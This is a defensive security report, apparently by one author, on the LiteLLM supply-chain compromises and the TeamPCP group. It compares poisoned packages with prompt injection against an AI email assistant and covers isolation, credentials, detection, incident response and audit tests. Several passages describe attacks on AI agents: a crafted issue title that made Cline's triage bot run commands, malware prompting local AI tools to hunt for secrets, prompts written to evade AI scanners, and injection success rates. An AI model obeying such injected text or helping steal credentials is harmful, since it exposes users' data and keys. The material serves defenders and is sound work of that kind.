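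### A rough count of victims

An attacker who wants as many victims as possible might multiply the number of organisations an attack reaches by its chance of success at each. The following calculation compares the March LiteLLM release with a hypothetical mass email aimed at AI assistants.

| Step | Poisoned release | Mass email |
|---|---|---|
| Starting number | 119,000 downloads (PyPI's count, rounded down) | 100,000 emails (assumed) |
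| Share that stands for a separate organisation the attack can reach | 2% (assumed) | 5%, each with an agent that reads the email and can send data out (assumed) |
| Organisations reached | 2,380 | 5,000 |
| Chance of stealing something useful at each | 50% (assumed) | 2.8% (Shaikh and Montaruli's rate for secrets that reached the attacker's server, borrowed from tests of tool poisoning) |
| Victims | 1,190 | 140 |

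Not every download represents a separate victim, as the postmark-mcp case showed. If separate organisations made up 0.2% of the downloads instead of 2%, the release would have had 119 victims and the comparison would favour the email.

The email column is just as uncertain. The email would have 20 victims at the 0.4% success rate for Claude Fable 5, and 1,145 at the 22.9% average for every kind of success in Shaikh and Montaruli's tests. An attacker could also send a million emails for little more than the cost of 100,000, although mail providers would be more likely to notice and block them.

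The calculation can't establish which route produces more victims, but it shows that the most important unknowns are the number of organisations behind the downloads and the number of agents that read strangers' text while holding useful permissions. It also leaves out the size of each loss. A stolen cloud key may let a criminal replace an entire product, while a prompt injection against an email assistant may expose a single conversation.

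For a single company, the risk depends more on its own installation habits than on the attacker's preferences. A pipeline that installed the newest LiteLLM from PyPI once a day at a random time would have had about an 11% chance of fetching a malicious version on 24 March and about a 7% chance on 21 October, or about a 17% chance of fetching one at least once. A company that installed the newest version at 12 random moments in the year would have had about a 0.6% chance. One that used a lock file and a one-day cooldown for every install would have avoided both attacks.

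The email assistant has no equivalent of a cooldown for incoming mail. Suppose it receives 50 hostile emails in a year and each has an independent 0.4% chance of success. The chance of at least one success would be 18%, and at the 12.4% rate for GPT-5.5, it would be almost certain. Independence is a poor assumption, as the results for Opus 4.6 suggest, and 50 is a guess. Still, once the developer has set up a lock file and a cooldown, hostile text is likely to be the larger remaining risk to the assistant. The developer's laptop and the build pipeline hold more powerful credentials than the assistant and run far more outside code, so component attacks deserve most of the attention there.

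### Was TeamPCP after AI?

Trend Micro wrote that the March campaign "did not specifically target AI infrastructure" and that LiteLLM was caught in its "blast radius". The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, says the group did target AI infrastructure.

The order of events in March supports Trend Micro's view. TeamPCP hit the Trivy scanner on 19 March, npm packages on 20 March, Trivy's Docker Hub images on 22 March and the KICS scanner on 23 March, before reaching LiteLLM on 24 March. Stolen credentials appear to have determined much of this route. The malware also took whatever it could find, including database passwords, VPN keys and the wallets of ten cryptocurrencies. It specifically targeted machines that help run the Solana network, which a group interested mainly in AI would have had little reason to do.

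The attackers still chose LiteLLM deliberately. Within the day before the attack, they registered a lookalike of LiteLLM's web address to receive the stolen data. But they may have chosen it for its millions of downloads and the cloud keys stored alongside it, with the model keys secondary.

TeamPCP's later behaviour fits the Cloud Security Alliance's view better. By September the group was changing the settings of AI coding assistants and selling the AI credentials it stole. Both accounts can be right if an opportunistic group found in March that AI components were profitable and then began to seek them out. Google's descriptions fit this sequence. In May Google wrote that the group had "begun targeting" AI environments, and in September that the group mainly targeted them. No published evidence shows what the group intended in March.

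There is a market for what they took. In its November 2025 report, Google Threat Intelligence Group judged that malware used by APT28, a Russian state-backed group, probably relied on stolen access tokens to query a language model while it ran. Google's May report lists programs that pool many AI accounts behind one address and could help people resell access. According to Coker, the September report mentions a criminal server that managed more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including keys for cloud and AI services.

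TeamPCP's motive matters little for the email assistant, because the keys stored beside the gateway library make the assistant worth attacking either way. If the group was opportunistic, a small company can't assume it is too obscure to be hit, because the attackers took whatever their malware reached. If the group now seeks out AI systems, the developer also has to watch the coding agent's settings, which ordinary security tools may ignore.

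### When one route opens the other

Some attacks use a component to deliver a prompt, and others use a prompt to capture a component.

QUIETVAULT is malware that steals GitHub and npm tokens. Google listed it in November 2025 as observed in real operations. After taking the tokens, it looks for AI command-line tools installed on the machine and prompts them to search for other secrets. It then uploads what it has stolen to a public GitHub repository.

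By that point the attacker's code is already running, so the attacker doesn't need the prompt to get in. The prompt's advantage is flexibility. A conventional stealer works through a fixed list of files, while an agent can read an unfamiliar folder and recognise a password in somebody's notes. The agent may also refuse, and a model that resists injection could limit this second search, but it could not recover the tokens that ordinary code had already taken.

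Attackers also use prompts to help component attacks evade detection by AI tools. Google's November 2025 report lists another program in real use, FRUITSHELL, that contains prompts meant to get it past AI-based security systems. Mitchell reports that TeamPCP's campaigns used prompt injection to influence how AI tools judged malicious code.

The Cline case of February 2026 ran the other way, from text to a poisoned release. The developers of Cline, an open-source coding agent, had set up an AI bot to sort problem reports, which anyone could file on its GitHub page. On 9 February the security researcher Adnan Khan disclosed a weakness. An attacker could file a report with a specially worded title that made the bot run commands, then use a cache shared with the release workflow to reach the credentials for publishing Cline. The developers disabled the bot's workflow, but a publishing token remained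 valid.

On 17 February someone used a compromised npm token to publish Cline 2.3.0. Its install script installed the OpenClaw agent, which users had not asked for. The release was available for about eight hours and had roughly 4,000 downloads.

Cline confirmed the unauthorised release and the compromised token. It is less certain that the token was stolen through the bot. This is the usual explanation and a likely one, because the release came eight days after Khan's publication and required exactly the kind of credential Khan had described.

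If that explanation is right, the attacker began with no publishing account and obtained one by writing to a bot. In that case, the attack combined the easy entry of a prompt-level attack with the reach of a compromised package, so there was no trade-off between the two. A project that connects an agent to its public inbox should therefore treat the agent as part of its release security. This bot could have read reports and attached labels without permission to run commands or a cache shared with the workflow that published the software.

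### Defences that serve both routes

Most measures that keep out a malicious package do nothing about a hostile email, and vice versa. The measures that help with both limit what an attacker gains after either attack succeeds.

| Defence | Against harmful code in a component | Against hostile text |
|---|---|---|
| Lock file and cooldown | Strong against releases that someone detects quickly | None, except for text that arrives in an update |
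| A model that resists injection | None, unless the malware needs the model's help | Strong but imperfect |
| Human approval of tool calls | None against code that acts directly | Good for rare, serious actions, if people read the request |
| Credentials with narrow rights | Limits what a stolen credential can do | Limits what the agent's tools can do |
| Keeping secrets off the machine where the agent runs | Leaves less for the code to steal | Leaves less for the agent to find and reveal |
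| Blocking connections to unapproved addresses | Stops simple theft, but not theft through an approved service | The same |
| Keeping agents that read outsiders' text away from release pipelines | Protects everyone who installs the project's releases | Stops a message from becoming a release |

Blocking unapproved addresses gives limited protection because attackers can send stolen data through approved services. QUIETVAULT sent its stolen data to GitHub, which many developers' machines must be able to reach, and an email assistant can leak data through the mail service it is meant to use. Limiting what credentials permit is more reliable because it doesn't depend on recognising the attacker's destination. If the mailbox token allows the assistant to write drafts but not send them, an attacker can't use that token to forward a customer's message to a stranger, whether the attack comes through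 a malicious library or a hostile email. The drawback is that an employee has to send each draft.

For the email assistant, the lock file and cooldown should come first because they take an afternoon to set up and remove most of the risk from short-lived releases. After that, an hour spent narrowing the permissions of the mailbox token and database account is more useful than an hour spent on either type of attack alone. The company should then test the assistant with its own hostile emails, repeating and rewording each one, before it pays for more package scanning. A team whose agent reads only the team's own documents can postpone these tests. A team that publishes software to others should first check whether any agent in its pipeline reads text from the public.

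## Limiting, finding and cleaning up a compromise

Even with a lock file and a cooldown, the email assistant's developer could install malware that stays hidden for a week, or a harmful change inside an urgent security fix. The company therefore has to plan for a bad component getting in.

### Splitting the assistant into parts

The gateway library, the email MCP server and the refund script all run under one account on the assistant's cloud machine, so running them as separate processes does little to keep their secrets apart. *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (박, 2026) reports that the October malware collected, among other things, the environment variables of every process it could read. On Linux, a program can normally read the environment variables of any other process under the same account. Even if the company passed the mailbox token only to the email server, a malicious gateway library could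 still read it.

Giving each part its own account closes that route. A container isolates a program further by giving it its own view of the machine's files and processes. Containers on one machine still share the operating system's kernel, so a kernel flaw can let a program escape its container. A virtual machine has its own kernel and isolates better, but it needs more memory and upkeep.

An operator can also undo a container's protection by giving the container too much access. In March, the LiteLLM malware tried to read every secret in a Kubernetes cluster, which works only if the container's account is allowed to read them. Permission to control Docker, a common program for running containers, usually gives control of the whole machine. An assistant would need that permission to start a local MCP server in a container. It is safer to run the email server as a separate service, with its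 own login, and have the assistant connect to it over the network.

Another weak point of cloud machines is the metadata service, an internal address where programs can collect temporary credentials for the machine's cloud role, the set of rights it has in the company's cloud account. According to 박, the October malware collected these credentials too. Containers can often reach the same address, so the company should block access for any component that doesn't need it.

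Suppose the company gives each part its own container and account, and moves the provider keys to a separate gateway server.

| Part that turns harmful | What it can no longer read | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant program and its libraries | Provider keys, mailbox token, database password | Read conversations, spend up to the virtual key's limit, and ask the other parts to read mail or orders |
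| Gateway | Mailbox token, database password | Copy the provider keys and every prompt and reply, or alter replies so that the assistant calls its tools |
| Email MCP server | Provider keys, database password | Read the mailbox and do anything else the token permits |
| Refund script | Provider keys, mailbox token | Read every order that its database account can read |

A general-purpose credential stealer in the assistant program would probably find only the virtual key, because it wouldn't be written to request messages from the email server. An attacker who had studied this company could write code that does. The split also leaves one developer with four things to update. If there is time for only one change, separating the email server is a good choice, since it keeps the mailbox token away from the gateway library's many dependencies.

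Not installing a library protects better than any container. In May 2026, attackers published a malicious version of mistralai, the Python library of the model provider Mistral AI. LiteLLM had nothing to clean up because it sends requests to Mistral directly over the web and never installs that library.

### Credentials that are worth less to a thief

According to Martin, Wiz found that the October attackers were testing stolen AWS logins within about four and a half hours of the upload. They were checking which of Amazon's AI models each account could use. This matches LLMjacking, a crime in which attackers run AI services on someone else's cloud account and leave the owner with the bill.

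The email assistant gets its models from two outside providers, so its cloud role needs no permission to run AI models. Removing that permission would not affect the assistant and would make a stolen login less useful. A monthly spending limit on each provider key caps the loss if a thief takes the key, though reaching the limit would also stop the assistant.

Short credential lifetimes reduce the damage after a clean-up, but give little protection while the malware is still on the machine. A credential that expires after an hour would be useless to a thief who first tried it four hours later. But the October release also contained a backdoor that ran the stealer again every hour (Singh, 2026, *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*). While it was running, the attackers could have collected new credentials about as fast as the old ones expired.

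The build pipeline needs a different arrangement because it handles the key that deploys the assistant. The developer can divide it into two jobs on separate machines:

- The first job installs the dependencies, runs the tests and builds a container image. It holds no secrets.
- The second job holds the deployment key and puts the finished image into service. It installs nothing and runs none of the project's code.

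Splitting the jobs keeps the deployment key away from a malicious dependency in the first job. The dependency could still alter the image, which the second job would then deploy, so the live assistant still needs its own isolation.

On the laptop, the coding agent can work in a virtual machine that has no cloud login and whose GitHub token can only propose changes to one repository. The virtual machine should not contain the developer's browser profile, because the October malware took saved browser passwords and cookies, along with credentials for Claude, Codex, Gemini and Cursor.

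### Approved destinations and what still gets through

A firewall can block every outgoing connection except those to approved addresses. After the split, the email assistant's gateway needs to reach the two model providers, its email server needs to reach the mail provider, and its refund script needs to reach the database. The assistant program needs to reach only these three parts.

Both LiteLLM attacks sent stolen data to lookalikes of LiteLLM's web address. The attackers registered the first within a day of the March attack and the second on 13 October, eight days before the malicious release. A list of known malicious addresses probably would not have included either one in time. Allowing connections only to approved addresses blocks such lookalikes even if nobody has identified them as malicious.

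Malware can still use the approved services. According to Datadog Security Labs, the malware that TeamPCP put into the Trivy scanner in March switched to GitHub if the direct transfer failed and the malware had found a usable GitHub token. The October backdoor also used GitHub, in its case to look up the address of the server that would send it more code.

The live assistant has no reason to contact GitHub, so the company can leave GitHub off that list. The laptop and the pipeline do need it, so a firewall on them would have let the backdoor look up its server's address on GitHub. The firewall would then have blocked the connection to the server, unless the attackers had also put the server on an approved service.

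A malicious email MCP server can email stolen data to the attacker, as postmark-mcp did with copies of customers' messages. A malicious gateway could send data to an approved model provider using the attacker's account. A firewall that checks only the destination can't distinguish that account from the victim's. Isolation limits the damage in both cases, because the email server has no provider keys to send and the gateway has no mailbox token.

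An approved list also needs maintenance, because services change addresses and an update may need a new one. The developer can record the assistant's normal connections for a week before blocking anything. Once blocking starts, each blocked connection is worth checking before anyone adds its address to the list.

### Signs that something is wrong

The March malware became noticeable because each Python process it started launched another, a fault that Integrity360 calls a "fork bomb". It affected McMahon's laptop, and Trend Micro describes engineers seeing production systems fail with processors at 100%. An alarm for a sudden rise in the number of processes would have caught this, but it would miss a stealer that runs once and exits, so the company needs to watch for other signs too.

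**Start-up files.** The October release added three files, cook.pth, cook.py and sitecustomize.py, to the folder of installed packages. Both .pth files and sitecustomize.py can run code whenever Python starts, but they also have legitimate uses, so finding one does not by itself prove a compromise. Investigators can compare the folder with a clean install made from the same lock file and examine any file that appears in only one of them.

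Any contact with a domain registered in the last month deserves an alert, and that rule would have covered both lookalike addresses. A recording of the traffic would not show what the attackers took, because the October malware encrypted the data with a key that only they could recover. An investigator would know that data had left the machine but would have to assume the worst about its contents.

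**A release that doesn't match its source.** In March, the two malicious versions had no release on GitHub. The October version had a matching tag, so a check that only looked for a tag would have passed. Singh compared the contents and found that the version number in the tagged code was 1.108.0. The source archive on PyPI matched a later commit, apart from five edited files.

Four of those five edits also appear in LiteLLM's legitimate releases, so users would soon ignore a tool that flagged every difference. The fifth was a single line that configured the build program to include an extra folder. That folder was only in the prebuilt wheels, not in the source archive, so a reviewer has to examine the file that pip will install.

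**Odd activity in the cloud account.** The October malware checked with AWS whether each stolen key worked. AWS can record that request, but it could look normal because it came from the victim's own machine. The later tests are easier to spot. A request to list Amazon's available AI models is suspicious in an account that has never used them, as is a login from an unfamiliar network.

The developer can also plant a fake cloud key that no program uses and set an alert for any attempt to use it. The alert can reveal a theft only after it has happened, but an attempt to use the key has few innocent explanations.

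### When a clean result is wrong

After the March attack, LiteLLM published several ways to check for the malicious versions. Each could miss an affected machine or make things worse.

One check was to run "pip show litellm", which prints the installed version. Because pip is itself a Python program, this would have launched the malware if version 1.82.8 was installed and no Python program had started since. It is safer to read the version from the names of the installed folders, preferably on a copy of the disk.

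Another was a command that looked for litellm_init.pth in a single Python 3.13 folder. Many projects keep their packages in their own environments, and McMahon's infected copy was in one that uvx had created for an MCP server. The search has to cover every Python environment and every package cache.

LiteLLM also shared a community-written script that searches the logs of a company's GitHub pipelines. By default, it covers jobs that started between 08:00 and 12:44 UTC. According to PyPI, the quarantine came at about 13:11, so the script would skip jobs that started in the last 27 minutes of the exposure. If GitHub refuses access to a log or has deleted it, the script counts that job as clean.

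The script's search pattern also misses installations made with uv, because it matches "litellm-1.82.8", the form pip prints after an installation, but not "litellm==1.82.8", the form uv prints. A team that installs everything with uv could see "No matches found" even after installing the malware dozens of times. LiteLLM warned users to review the script before running it, and a quick script on the day after an attack is better than none. But a developer who sees "No matches found" should still check the lock files and package caches before anyone declares the company safe.

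### What to do, in order

Suppose the email assistant's developer learns that the cloud machine installed LiteLLM 1.107.0 on the morning of 21 October.

1. Isolate the machine. Cut its network access through the cloud provider's firewall, but leave it running, because switching it off erases its memory. Stop the build pipeline as well, so that it doesn't deploy another copy. Customers will have to wait for replies.

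2. Copy the evidence. Take a snapshot of the disk, and of the memory if the provider allows it, then save the pipeline, firewall and cloud logs somewhere the machine can't reach. The October attacker deleted records from LiteLLM's own pipeline, so logs that leave a system as it writes them are the most useful. Restrict access to the copies, because they may contain secrets. In March, LiteLLM reported a separate bug that could put customers' API keys into logs in readable form.

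3. Remove what would survive a reinstall. After the March release, that means the malware's background service, and BeyondMachines also advises Kubernetes users to look for unauthorised programs in the part of the cluster reserved for its own software. For the October release, 박 advises deleting the malicious files before using pip to install version 1.106.2, because starting pip would run them again. It is safer to build a new machine from a clean image. The backdoor could download and run any code the attackers chose, so no published list of files can be complete.

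4. Revoke every credential the old machine could reach, working from a device that never had the malware. Start with those that let someone change software or create more credentials, such as cloud and GitHub access. Then replace the mailbox token, the provider keys and the database password. Put the new ones only on the rebuilt machine.

5. Check caches, images and lock files. On 21 October, the Docker labels "latest", "main-latest" and "main-stable" all pointed to a malicious image, so a server could have run it without anyone choosing version 1.107.0. Deleting the image from the registry did not delete the copies on servers that had already fetched it. Compare the hash of each stored image with the published malicious one, and rebuild any image made that day.

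6. Look for later misuse. Search for logins, cloud accounts and GitHub keys that nobody in the company created, changes to pipelines, and new forwarding rules in the mailbox. Check what each provider key has spent. If customers' emails may have left the company, ask a lawyer whether it has to tell them or a regulator.

LiteLLM's March instructions put replacing secrets before inspecting the machine. That order is dangerous if somebody then copies the new secrets to the old machine, where the October backdoor would have stolen them within an hour. If two people are available, one can revoke credentials from a clean laptop while the other preserves the evidence. A developer working alone should spend only minutes on the first three steps, and can build the replacement machine after revoking the old credentials.

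Creating a new key does not cancel the old one on many services, which let both work at once so that programs can switch over smoothly. The developer should try each old credential from the clean device and confirm that the service refuses it. In October, the attacker got in with a key that LiteLLM had listed for revocation in May.

The list should also include secrets that nobody can prove were stolen. OSV's *Two LiteLLM versions published containing credential harvesting malware* (2026) advised anyone who had run the March releases to assume that all credentials available to LiteLLM might be exposed. CloudSEK, a threat intelligence company, includes secrets in a program's memory, in a build job's settings, on disk and in the metadata service. If the October malware had reached a gateway server's database, it could also have taken every provider key stored there.

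According to Jensen and Wang, LiteLLM locked its public registries and removed every member from its GitHub organisation except one account it was sure the attacker had not touched. It had traced the tokens it believed the attacker could have accessed, but decided to revoke every token for every internal system and supplier anyway. A company of fifteen people may find revoking everything easier than working out exactly what the attacker saw.

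Going back to an older version is also only a temporary fix. LiteLLM recommended 1.106.2 as a safe version but planned to disclose a different vulnerability on 27 October, so users who had just gone back would soon have needed another update.

### How quickly thieves use what they take

Version 1.107.0 reached PyPI at about 11:40 UTC, so the AWS tests that Wiz saw had begun by about 16:10. PyPI quarantined the release at 13:23. A company that learned of the compromise then had less than three hours before somebody began testing stolen logins. It may have had even less time, because 16:10 is roughly the latest the tests could have begun, and other thefts may have left no trace.

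The company should therefore know who can revoke each credential when the developer is asleep or on holiday, to avoid a delay like the one LiteLLM had with its Docker images.

G DATA (2026) warns that thieves may wait before using stolen credentials, so a first day without suspicious activity does not mean the danger has passed. Data from the March campaign was still in circulation in August. Revoking a credential protects against both early and late use, whereas watching the logs for a week protects only against use during that week.

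### Were 2,500 organisations hit?

In August 2026, CloudSEK linked the March attack to more than 2,500 organisations. It based its figures on stolen files and logs that it obtained from confidential sources, according to The Hacker News' *Malicious LiteLLM Releases Tied to Trivy Hack May Have Exposed 2,100+ Organizations* (2026). The article gives 2,100 in its headline and 2,500 in its text, and states that the totals are not a count of victims.

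SecurityWeek's *Over 2,500 Organizations Impacted by LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* and CPO Magazine's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack Affects Over 2,500 Organizations* also report that the attack exposed about 434,000 pipelines, but this is probably a count of files. The Hacker News reports 434,000 captured files, and Ofonagoro (2026), in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*, reports that the security company Hudson Rock counted 433,909 files and 118,829 sets of data from build machines. One pipeline can produce many files and many sets of data.

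The most important correction is that most of the data thefts probably came from the compromise of Trivy, which began on 19 March, rather than from LiteLLM. Codekeeper's *Trivy Compromise, Not LiteLLM, Drove Most of the March Supply Chain Exposure* reports that SOCRadar, another security company, identified 2,188 organisations and found that 95% had lost their data before 24 March, the day the malicious LiteLLM releases first appeared. SecurityWeek's *Trivy, Not LiteLLM Behind the 2,500 Org Compromise* later put the share at over 95%.

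That leaves about 109 identified organisations whose data the attackers could have taken through LiteLLM. The rough estimate of 1,190 victims, based on PyPI's download count, is more than ten times as high. The true number may lie between these figures, because the collection may be incomplete and some stolen files may not identify their owner.

| Figure | Counted by | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
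| More than 119,000 | PyPI | Downloads of the two March releases |
| About 49,000 | Wiz | Downloads of the October release |
| About 434,000 | CloudSEK | Captured files, often reported as pipelines |
| More than 2,500 | CloudSEK | Organisations that the data links to possible exposure |
| 2,488 | Hudson Rock | Business web domains in the data |
| 2,188 | SOCRadar | Organisations it could identify |
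| About 109 | 5% of SOCRadar's total | Identified organisations that lost data on or after 24 March |

An organisation is exposed if an attacker obtained one of its secrets or had the chance to, and breached if somebody used it to get into the organisation's systems. An exposed key may have expired, belonged to an empty test account or stopped working before anyone tried it. CloudSEK's list includes Nvidia, Samsung and Deutsche Bahn, but the company warns that a listing does not prove a successful compromise and that each case needs its own investigation.

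CloudSEK lets anyone search its data by company name or domain and labels each match as high or medium confidence. A match is a good reason to revoke credentials, but a company with no match may still have been compromised, because the search covers only the files that CloudSEK obtained. SOCRadar's finding means that a team that checked only for LiteLLM may have checked for the wrong program. Anyone who ran Trivy in a pipeline from 19 March onwards should also check for its malicious versions.

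The AWS tests in October show that the attackers tried to use what they had stolen, so the lack of publicly confirmed breaches is only weak evidence that none occurred.

### The TeamPCP arrests

According to Qualysec, the FBI issued an alert on 2 July 2026 linking TeamPCP to the attacks on Trivy, LiteLLM, KICS and Telnyx. On 26 August, Australian police charged two men from Western Australia, aged 21 and 23, with 14 offences between them. Police allege that both were "principal participants" in the group and were paid in cryptocurrency (Martin, 2026, *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree*). The charges, which have not been proven in court, include unauthorised modification of data and dealing with the proceeds of crime.

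*Two alleged TeamPCP members arrested and charged* (Otto, 2026) attributes more than 1,000 compromised organisations to the whole campaign. CloudSEK linked 2,500 organisations to the March attack alone, but it counted those exposed rather than those compromised. *Police Arrest Two Alleged TeamPCP Members Linked to Shai-Hulud Attacks* (Waqas, 2026) reports the theft of more than 500,000 credentials and at least 300 GB of data.

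The arrests may weaken TeamPCP, but they don't make any stolen credential safe. The group sold credentials to other criminals, who may still have them. *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia* (Krebs, 2026) reports that the source code of the third version of the Shai-Hulud worm appeared online in May, so other people can reuse it. The second attack on LiteLLM came eight weeks after the arrests, and nobody has publicly identified the attacker.

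### Testing whether the protection works

Official guidance and industry lists are a good source of questions for an audit. For example, the NSA warns about approved MCP servers that gain new capabilities, so an audit can check whether each tool still matches its approval record. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security advice, lists the main risks for agents and for MCP separately. Both lists include supply-chain attacks. The agent list also covers the abuse of identities and privileges, and the MCP list covers exposed tokens, missing logs and unapproved servers.

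A company can tick every item on these lists of risks without being able to respond to an attack. An auditor learns more by asking the company to do something and watching the result.

| What the company claims | What to ask it to do | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Each part reaches only what it needs | From inside the email server's container, try to read the provider keys, the database password and the metadata service | All three attempts fail |
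| Programs can contact only approved addresses | From each container, contact a harmless address that is not on the list | The firewall blocks it, and a named person receives an alert |
| New releases have to wait | Try to install a package version published that day, using both the main installer and the command that starts an MCP server | Both refuse |
| Approved tools have not changed | Pick one MCP tool and compare its description, version and permissions with the approval record | They match, or the record explains the change |
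| The company knows what was running | Name a past date and time, and ask for the exact version of every component | The answer comes from records, including those for MCP servers and build tools |
| It can revoke credentials quickly | Replace a working credential without warning, then try the old one | The service refuses the old one, and the assistant still works |
| It can rebuild | Recreate the assistant on an empty machine without copying anything from the old one | It runs, with the versions in the lock file |

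The revocation test needs a time limit. After the October attack, less than three hours passed between PyPI's quarantine and the first known tests of stolen logins, so a company that needs two days to replace all its credentials has failed, however good its written plan. The first attempt will probably break something, such as a forgotten old script, and it is better to discover that in a planned test than during an attack.

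A customer usually can't run these tests on a supplier's systems, but can ask for evidence that the supplier has run them. Useful evidence includes the date of the last revocation exercise, how long it took and what broke. The email assistant's developer can run all the tests in the table in about a day, and should repeat the relevant ones after adding a component or giving an existing one a new token.
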